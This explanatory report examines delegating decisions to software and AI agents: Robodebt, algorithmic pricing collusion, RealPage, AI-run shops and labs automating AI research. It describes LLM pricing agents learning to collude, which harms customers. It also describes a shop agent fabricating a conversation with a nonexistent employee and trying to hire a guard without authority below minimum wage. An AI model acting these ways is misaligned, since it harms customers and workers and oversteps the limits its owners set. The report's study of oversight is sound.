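In Australia, a person's benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. The tax office had only the total that each employer reported for a period of employment, which the employer could give as the whole financial year. Robodebt's software divided this total equally among the fortnights in the period, a method called *income averaging*. If the average was higher than the earnings a person had reported,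 and the person did not explain the difference, the software treated the average as correct.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. She receives benefits for the second half and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer lists the whole year as her period of employment, so the software spreads the A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, or A$1,000 each. She now appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she received benefits.

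She owes nothing, but Robodebt would calculate a debt whose size depends on the benefit rules. With invented rates, suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450, so over 13 fortnights she would seem to have been overpaid A$5,850. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the supposed debt to A$6,435.

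Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would have given the right answer for this woman too if her employer had stated the dates she worked. The errors therefore fell on people with irregular work, many of whom need benefits for part of the year. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it was especially unsuitable for students because the academic year and the tax year cover different months. A student who graduates in December and then starts a full-time job has very different incomes within one tax year.

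### The reversed burden of proof

Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared tax and benefit records for years. Each year it picked out about 20,000 cases in which an overpayment seemed most likely. It treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate, so a compliance officer reviewed each case by checking the file, contacting the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, requiring the employer to provide details.

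Under Robodebt, the department planned to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. The savings depended on using as few staff as possible. The department wrote to recipients telling them to go online and explain the discrepancy, and deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters. If a recipient did not respond or could not provide acceptable evidence, the software raised a debt. The government could then deduct money from the person's benefits, take their tax refund or send debt collectors.

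From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 of these letters a week, about the number of cases its officers had once reviewed in a year. The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the department calculated debts and notified people of them during this online phase, according to a passage quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). The department had removed the person who would have checked the system's output, whereas experiments on automation bias usually test whether a person will check a machine's output.

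The department shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to show that they did not owe a debt. One recipient, quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Challenging debts*, described the department's message as "pay it or prove you don't owe it". Many recipients could not prove it, because the letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier and the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people could not tell what they needed to disprove.

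Other people never saw the letters, which went to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online phase. Some recipients had logged on and confirmed the correct total for their year's earnings, but they were not warned that the software would spread it over fortnights they had not worked.

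### Five years of warnings

The government received warnings about averaging before and throughout the scheme. The most important are listed below, based on the Commission's overview and Justice Murphy's Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw welfare policy, doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The minister, Scott Morrison, agreed in February 2015 to work on changing the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet said no change was needed and did not mention averaging |
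| December 2016 to January 2017 | Journalists reported wrong debts and a suicide, and welfare organisations complained to the government | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media |
| Up to May 2017 | About 29 decisions by an appeals tribunal rejected averaging as a basis for a debt | The Department of Human Services corrected the individual cases but kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Draft advice from the law firm Clayton Utz said averaging was not permissible | Neither department had the advice finalised or acted on it |
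| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for averaging in a case before the Federal Court | The Department of Human Services sought another opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped using it as sole proof in November |

The tribunal's decisions had little effect beyond the people who had appealed. The tribunal did not publish the decisions, so other recipients might not know that anyone had won. The department did not appeal them to a higher level, where it might have received a ruling that was harder to ignore.

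Most of the scheme's reviews came after the press had exposed its faults. According to figures in the Australian Government's response to the Commission, the online phase involved 220,439 reviews, and two later versions of the scheme added 928,751, about 81% of the total. By then the department had hired many temporary staff to deal with enquiries because the online system worked so badly. But the department still accepted averaging as proof, so the extra staff did not solve the problem.

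The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, could have intervened early but reported in April 2017 that the software's rules accurately reflected the law. The Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* repeats that the debts were accurate decisions based on the information the department had at the time. The department could meet this very low standard by correctly dividing A$26,000 by 26, even if the woman in the example never earned A$1,000 in any fortnight.

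Ministers later cited the Ombudsman's report as evidence that Robodebt was lawful. But the Commission found that officials had at first given the Ombudsman only a new, favourable legal opinion. When the Ombudsman pressed for the 2014 advice, they provided it with a false explanation of why that advice no longer applied. Department of Human Services staff also had considerable input into the report. The Ombudsman was formally independent but relied on the department for much of what it knew about the scheme.

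### How the courts ended it

Journalists reported the wrong debts within months of the full launch, but the scheme continued until recipients brought two lawsuits in 2019. In the first, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In the second, *Amato*, the government settled after receiving the Solicitor-General's advice and agreed to a court declaration, made on 27 November, that the debt was invalid. A minister had announced on 19 November that the government would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

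The delegation was always revocable, in this report's terms. The department still had staff who could ask for payslips, and a minister could end averaging with an announcement. Yet almost three years passed between the first widespread press reports and that announcement.

Critics of Robodebt had two advantages that critics of a complex AI system might lack. Income averaging was simple enough that anyone with payslips and a calculator could show it was wrong, and the payslips came from employers, not from the software. Showing that a system had misjudged someone would be much harder if it weighed hundreds of facts and its operator could not explain how.

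A class action began on the day of the minister's announcement. The government promised refunds in May 2020 and settled the action that November. The court found the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion, or about A$4,100 per person. The government had recovered about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people. In June 2021 Justice Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of the refunds. The law firm, Gordon Legal, had agreed to be paid only if it won, and he doubted that anyone could have brought the case otherwise.

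The Commission then uncovered documents that the claimants had not seen, and two claimants applied to appeal against the settlement. On 23 June 2026, Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia approved a new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It requires the government to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered to claim.

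Many claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750, or A$1,000 if the government never collected their debt but they can show that it harmed them. Others can claim for larger losses, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to that death. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the inquiry found at least three suicides linked to the scheme. The court expects the administrators to make all the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by the end of July 2028, 13 years after Robodebt began.

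The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so it seems to include about A$1 billion that the government had claimed but never collected. The settlements cost up to A$660 million.

Preventing another scheme like Robodebt requires changes to how government works, as well as refunds for wrongful debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body to audit such systems. Other recommendations addressed the ways officials had avoided correction, for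 example by having the tribunal's successor publish important decisions and giving heads of departments a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. But it promised only to consider acting on the legal framework and the audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, had criticised averaging in an article that influenced one of the tribunal's decisions. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he finds that later reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

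### Whether officials or the software were to blame

Robodebt is arguably not a case of deference, because ministers and officials caused the harm by choosing the rule, which the software applied exactly as instructed. Strong evidence supports this view. The Commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and Justice Beach called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". In 2021 Justice Murphy had seen little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. Documents that emerged later led claimants to allege that certain officials had known it was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent. The government settled, so no trial decided these allegations.

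The objection largely explains how Robodebt began. Officials adopted averaging because it promised large savings, not because they thought software was a better judge than a compliance officer, and they were warned that it might be unlawful. The department did not need automation to raise unlawful debts. In 2015 it ran a manual version in which staff relied on the same tax data when recipients did not respond. A person who had to apply the same rule could have made the same mistake, although Sun took the Commission's main message to be that a human should have been in the loop.

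Automation did make the scheme possible on such a scale. At 20,000 reviews a year, compliance officers would have needed about 43 years to get through the first 866,857 discrepancies. They would also have found many of the errors if they had kept contacting employers, a check that the software removed.

Deference better explains why the scheme lasted. For years, the department treated a calculated debt as correct unless the recipient could disprove it, and the Ombudsman accepted the calculation as accurate. But the Ombudsman was deferring partly to officials' assurances, not just to the software. Robodebt is therefore good evidence that an institution can do serious harm by accepting a machine's output, even when no capable or misaligned AI is involved. It is weaker evidence about what institutions will do when a machine decides better than their staff.

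Dunlop, in *Robodebt was both a crime and a preventable disaster*, argues that if the government had changed the law in 2015 to make the policy lawful, the scheme would probably still be running. The Commission thought parliament and the public would have opposed such a change, so it might not have passed. If it had passed, averaging would have been just as inaccurate, but the recipients who sued in 2019 would have lost their main legal argument. The courts could correct the software because the law already required the government to use people's actual fortnightly income.

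## Prices set by software and a shop run by an AI agent

The people whom Robodebt harmed could not switch it off, and the department that could was counting on the savings. A business owner who profits from a machine's decisions may likewise leave them alone even if they harm customers, and competing sellers who let similar software set their prices are in this position. An owner who loses money on the decisions, such as one whose shop is run at a loss by an AI agent, has a good reason to take them back.

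### How pricing software learns not to compete

Suppose two kiosks sell the same drinks on the same street. If they compete hard, each earns $20 a day. If they set prices as a single company would, each earns $40. But either could then undercut the other slightly, take most of the customers and earn $55 that day. Owners who agree not to undercut each other break competition law in most countries, and their talks may leave evidence.

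Software can reach the high price without any communication between sellers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated markets with a few sellers that each set prices with a Q-learning algorithm, which learns by simple trial and error. The algorithm estimates how much profit each possible price will bring in the long run, given what the sellers charged before. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, and it corrects its estimates based on the resulting profit.

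The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. When one undercut the others, they cut their prices too, and then all of them gradually returned to the high price. In the kiosk example, a kiosk that undercuts its rival might earn $55 on the first day, $20 on the second, $30 on the third and $40 on the fourth, for a total of $145, compared with $160 if it had kept its price. An algorithm that has tried this often enough will estimate that undercutting earns less. The result held when costs and demand differed between sellers, when the number of sellers changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

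Calvano and colleagues measured how far the algorithms had moved from competition with an index of *profit gain*:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If each kiosk earns $36 a day, the profit gain is (36 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.8. A value of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the sellers do as well as a monopoly would. The profit gain can fall below 0 in a price war. Profit alone would be a poor guide to competition because its meaning depends on the market. If the monopoly profit were $100 a day instead of $40, the same $36 would give a profit gain of only 0.2, and the kiosks would still be competing fairly hard.

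The index leaves out what customers lose, including those who go without a drink because of the price. Calculating it also requires the competitive and monopoly profits, which a researcher can work out for a simulated market but rarely knows for a real one.

A Q-learning algorithm starts with no knowledge and makes many costly mistakes while learning, which a real business might not tolerate. Large language models already have some knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents built on such models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, and they got similar results in auctions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls the subject of these experiments "autonomous algorithmic collusion", meaning that learning algorithms reach such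 outcomes although no person designed them to collude.

Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions greatly affected how high their prices went. A shopkeeper who rewrote an instruction for an unrelated reason could therefore raise prices for everyone in town without learning that the wording was the cause. They also found that concern about starting a price war contributed to the high prices.

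Agents can also avoid competing by dividing a market between them, as they did in the experiments in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). They chose how much of several products to supply, rather than setting prices.

All these agents served their owners well, so single-single alignment succeeded in these experiments. The harm fell on customers, because no agent was working for them. But simulated markets leave out much that might hold prices down, such as new sellers attracted by the high profits, so they can't show how often this happens in real markets.

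### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues, provides the best evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but there was no record of which stations had started using it. The researchers inferred which ones had from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. For example, a station that began changing its price many times a day had probably installed pricing software. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

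A station might adopt the software when its local market was changing for other reasons, so comparing adopters with other stations would not isolate the software's effect. Assad and colleagues therefore used the decisions of each brand's headquarters. If a brand adopts the software nationally, a station in a small town becomes more likely to use it, whatever is happening in that town.

In a working-paper version of the study, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adoption raised margins (the difference between what a station pays for fuel and what it charges) by an average of 9% at stations with local competitors, but had no such effect at stations without them. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did.

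The comparison between one adopter and two matters because software could raise profits in harmless ways, for instance by predicting demand better. In that case, stations with no competitors should have gained too, as should stations whose only rival still set prices by hand. Neither did, which suggests that the extra margin came from weaker competition. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study with others, cautiously wrote that adoption "may have softened competition".

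Drivers might not notice a 28% higher margin. Suppose a station sells petrol at €1.60 a litre and keeps 8 cents of it. The higher margin adds about 2.2 cents, or 1.4%, to the price, so filling a 50-litre tank costs €1.12 more. Petrol prices change by more than that for many other reasons.

The estimates assume that a headquarters' decision to buy pricing software affected margins only through the software, but the brand may have changed its business in other ways at the same time. Prices alone also cannot show how the software raised margins. The programs may have learned to punish undercutting, as in the simulations, or rival stations may have bought programs that shared a cautious design.

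### RealPage and the rent recommendations

Competitors who take pricing advice from the same company may not need to learn cooperation by trial and error. RealPage is the largest supplier of commercial software for setting apartment rents in the US. The US government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies to the case in January 2025. RealPage settled with the federal government before trial, so the government's claims about the software remain allegations.

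According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software recommended a rent for each floor plan and a price for each apartment. Two of RealPage's three products used confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The third used figures that landlords typed in, which had sometimes included confidential data.

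The software also used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling for rents, but it would recommend rents above the ceiling and never below the floor. For example, the floor might be $1,500 a month and the ceiling $2,000. If the model's own calculation gives $1,400 in a weak month, the software recommends $1,500. If the calculation gives $2,100 in a strong month, the software recommends $2,100. The two recommendations average $1,800, which is $50 more than the average of the model's own calculations.

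Landlords could decline a recommended price, but the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) summarises the complaint as alleging that RealPage made this difficult and slow. It also alleges that RealPage encouraged landlords to turn on "auto-accept", which put recommended prices into effect automatically. The Justice Department (2025) also said that RealPage's pricing advisers monitored whether landlords complied. The complaint, published by GovInfo, describes the advisers as a "check and balance" on property managers. Human oversight usually means checking a machine's decisions, but these advisers checked whether other people followed them.

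According to Multifamily Dive, the government also claims that Greystar, a large landlord, gave its standard auto-accept settings to a competitor, Willow Bridge, which had asked for them.

The government accused RealPage and the landlords of two unlawful agreements, one to share sensitive information and one to use software that aligned their prices. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, of which it had about 80%. It said competitors could not match RealPage's data without similar agreements with landlords.

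RealPage did not have to admit any wrongdoing. The natural defence in such a case is that landlords made the final decision. In a lawsuit over software from another company, Yardi, the defendants argued that the case should fail because the plaintiffs had not alleged that landlords stuck to the recommended prices. The Justice Department replied that competing landlords break the law if they jointly delegate key parts of their pricing to a common algorithm, even if they keep some authority to deviate from it.

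The government's position makes economic sense. Suppose a landlord would have asked for $1,900 for an apartment without the software. If the software recommends $2,000 and she asks for $1,950, she has rejected the recommendation, but the tenant still pays $50 more than she would have asked without the software.

### What the settlements changed

RealPage and the Justice Department announced their settlement in November 2025. Its main terms deal with the features that the government had objected to:

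| Alleged practice | Rule in the settlement |
|---|---|
| Recommendations used competitors' confidential data | With narrow exceptions, they may use only the landlord's own data and public data |
| RealPage trained its models on competitors' recent data | Confidential training data must be at least 12 months old and not come from active leases |
| Rents could go above the ceiling but not below the floor | Rents may go below the floor by the same percentage as above the ceiling, and the landlord sets the percentage |
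| RealPage pushed landlords to accept prices automatically | Each landlord sets its own conditions for auto-accept, and RealPage may not require or reward acceptance |
| Competing landlords discussed pricing at RealPage's meetings | RealPage may not discuss pricing strategies, or trends based on confidential data, at these meetings |

In the example with the floor and the ceiling, a landlord who allowed 10% either way would receive recommendations of $1,400 and $2,100, so the average would fall back to $1,750.

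RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government may inspect the software's code. RealPage pays no financial penalty (Real Estate News, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*, 2025). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). North Carolina's attorney general confirmed to WSOC-TV that the state's own case was still active at that point (*RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*).

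Renters had sued separately, starting in late 2022. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced settlements worth $359.9 million for people who rented apartments priced with RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants who settled denied wrongdoing. A court approved the settlements in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*), and renters have until 29 January 2027 to claim. The settlements do not establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much.

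Some critics think the federal settlement addressed the wrong problem. One of them, Hepner, told Common Dreams, "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The petrol study gives this objection some support, because margins rose without evidence that stations had pooled confidential data. The settlement still lets competing landlords use the same software, so their prices could stay aligned if the software's design, rather than the shared data, aligned them. The rules on auto-accept and price floors should reduce that risk, but only if landlords choose different settings.

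### The office shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, let an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers, mostly Anthropic staff, on the messaging service Slack. People did the physical work, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without making this clear to the agent.

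Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied only that it would bear the request in mind. It charged $3 for cola that staff could take for free from a neighboring fridge. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Staff talked it into discount codes and free goods. It once announced that it would abolish the codes, but was offering them again within days. Its worst loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

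On 31 March 2025, the shop's AI agent invented a conversation with a non-existent employee of Andon Labs. By the next morning it was promising to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. The company still concluded that AI middle managers were plausibly coming soon, because better tools and models could fix many of the agent's failures, and because an AI manager would only need to match a human one at a lower cost in some cases.

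The second phase used newer models and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic counts among its most effective changes. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so it always had to check with a person before buying.

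Anthropic also gave the agent an AI boss, named Seymour Cash, to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the boss approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the business improved in spite of the boss. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

Having one AI supervise another did not prevent every mistake. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and an employee had to point out that it had no authority to hire anyone. Unlike underpricing metal cubes, these mistakes might have made the shop money.

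### A shop on Union Street

Andon Labs opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. Stan (2026) describes the arrangement in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. The company signed a three-year lease and told Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to open a store and make a profit. It gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

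The results were poor. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish report based on a *New York Times* article, says that errors in the staff schedule closed the shop for several days. Luna ordered 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff toilet, and these ended up on sale in the shop. Nothing had a price tag, so customers had to ask Luna by telephone what things cost. Andon Labs has had similar trouble with an AI-run café in Stockholm. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) says that the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

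Within weeks of opening, Andon Market had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. If that meant sales, it was probably too low, because the rent of $7,500 a month comes to about $250 a day and one worker paid $23 an hour for eight hours costs another $184. That leaves $66 for the goods and everything else. The shop had still not made a profit by August, and in September Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to a report that it was losing money fast.

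People kept several important decisions. Andon Labs formally employs the workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, and handles personnel matters itself. People also stepped in before Luna's first dismissal, in August 2026, of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so Andon Labs asked it to check the policy and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

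The episode also shows how a person can steer a decision that an AI system formally makes. Andon Labs chose when to ask Luna and what to ask, and the answer was fairly predictable. Luna had real authority over stock such as candles and soap, but much less over staffing.

### Who notices, and who has a reason to act

Andon Labs pays for Luna's mistakes and can see them in its accounts. Its workers notice many of them first, because they unpack the deliveries. If the company lost patience, it could take away Luna's card the same day. Andon Labs runs the shop to learn how AI agents fail, and an ordinary shopkeeper would probably have given up sooner.

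Renters are in a much weaker position. Suppose software raises the rent on 1,000 apartments by $20 a month. The landlord gains $240,000 a year and has no complaint about the software. Each tenant loses $240 a year, too little to pay for a lawsuit. Tenants also can't know what their rent would otherwise have been, and comparing rents nearby won't help if other landlords use the same software. Only someone who can combine many small losses, such as a public prosecutor or the lawyers in a class action, has the means and a reason to intervene. This worked in the RealPage case, but about four years passed between the renters' first lawsuits and the approval of their settlements.

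Critics of the disempowerment argument point out that shareholders who know little about their company can still judge it by its profits. That check works well for the shop because most of its mistakes cost the owner money. With pricing software, however, higher profits may be the sign that something has gone wrong. The check would only partly work for a profitable Luna, whose owner would soon notice unsold candles but might not look closely at an unlawful contract or an underpaid worker that improved the accounts.

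### Power over people, or power over machines

The RealPage case mostly shows power shifting from some people to others. If the allegations are true, tenants lost some of the protection of competition, while landlords and RealPage gained. Landlords also gave up some authority over rents to RealPage, whose employees designed the floors, ceilings and auto-accept feature. People made these choices, and others later forced them to change course. This fits the view that AI is more likely to give a few people more power than to escape human control.

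Learned collusion is a harder case because the software can arrive at a high price that no person chose. The sellers could still end it. In the petrol study, margins rose only where both stations had adopted the software, so if the effect works in reverse, either owner could restore competition by setting prices by hand again. Neither owner has a reason to, and the customers, who do, don't control the software. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI may pursue profitable but harmful outcomes more effectively than people do. It does not show that sellers have lost control of their own prices. Nor did competitive pressure to delegate keep the margins up, because a station gained nothing by adopting the software alone.

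Courts may find learned collusion harder to correct than RealPage's software. The government's first two claims against RealPage relied on agreements between the company and its landlords, but two sellers whose agents learned separately to avoid a price war may never have agreed to anything. Fish and colleagues warn that this kind of pricing raises unique challenges for regulation. Legislators could still respond, for instance by limiting how pricing agents react to competitors. Customers have therefore not permanently lost their influence, though they would depend on a state willing to act for them against profitable firms.

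Andon Market can't yet test whether owners lose control to a capable agent, because Luna isn't good enough at running a shop. The founders can replace Luna's model, and Petersson told KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that they will do so as new ones come out, until one can make a profit. If one does, the founders will no longer have a loss to prompt them to check what the agent is doing.

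## AI laboratories that hand research to their own systems

Andon Labs can hope for a better shopkeeper because Anthropic keeps releasing better models, and Anthropic now leaves much of the work of building those models to Claude. OpenAI uses its own models in a similar way. Both companies delegate decisions, like a landlord who lets software set the rent, but the work they delegate shapes the agents they will depend on next. The owner of a shop can replace an agent that wastes money, but a bad research agent might help train its own replacement. AI developers call the end point of this process *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system builds its successor without human help.

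### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic rates research tasks on a scale of automation levels (AL) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the main levels. At AL0, AI plays no part in the task. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it works with no human involvement.

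Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing duplicated text from the training data improves a model. At AL3, she might ask Claude to write a program that finds the duplicates, check the program, and then tell Claude which models to train and which tests to run. At AL4, she would give Claude the question, monitor its progress and receive a finished comparison. Claude can therefore "lead" research even when a person has chosen the question.

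In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. In roughly another two-thirds of the work, Claude did large parts of a task while a person directed it closely (AL3). In total, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached AL5, as Campbell (2026) also reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

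The steep rise may overstate how much changed in six months. If Claude could already do many tasks with two or three corrections from a researcher, a modest improvement could move them all from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. A model that overrated Claude's independence would inflate the August figure, and probably the February one too, so the increase may be more reliable than either figure.

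Even a perfectly accurate index would be weak evidence of who is in control, because choosing the next model to train takes a few people a few meetings, while training and testing it takes thousands of hours.

### More agents, but how much more progress?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

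By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents' total hours had been lower than the staff's. The median researcher, ranked by use, was spending more than $600 a day on agents at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. But high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

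The agents also needed a lot of help. A person intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. One short correction would count, so this does not mean that people did half the work. But the figure leaves out tasks that failed even with help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded.

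More code and more experiments need not mean proportionally faster progress, because some steps still wait for people. At Anthropic, human code review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Computer scientists know this problem as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a project becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole project becomes

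1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. In an invented example, a project takes ten weeks, of which six go on writing code and four on reviewing it and deciding what to do next. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 weeks, so it is about 2.2 times faster. Even if the code took no time at all, the project would still take four weeks. A company that wanted to go much faster would have to hand over the reviewing and deciding too, and competition gives it a reason to.

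Outsiders can't easily tell how close Anthropic is to that point. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

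METR later had much better access, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it withheld from the public more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to protect secrets that could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. The people who delegate the research may therefore not know how much it is accelerating either.

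### Two papers that the experts rejected

AI systems quickly got better at reproducing published research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test called CORE-Bench, which gives a model a paper's code and data and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. The ability to do original research is harder to test, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

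Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by using the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike the data it was given before. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

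Reviewers rejected both papers. The paper on personas scored 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the one on tables scored 1. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre", and the other objected that the agent had tried a few signals that failed and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The agents lacked judgement about what to do with their results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their papers did not meet their own standard for success.

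Each of the two agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours.

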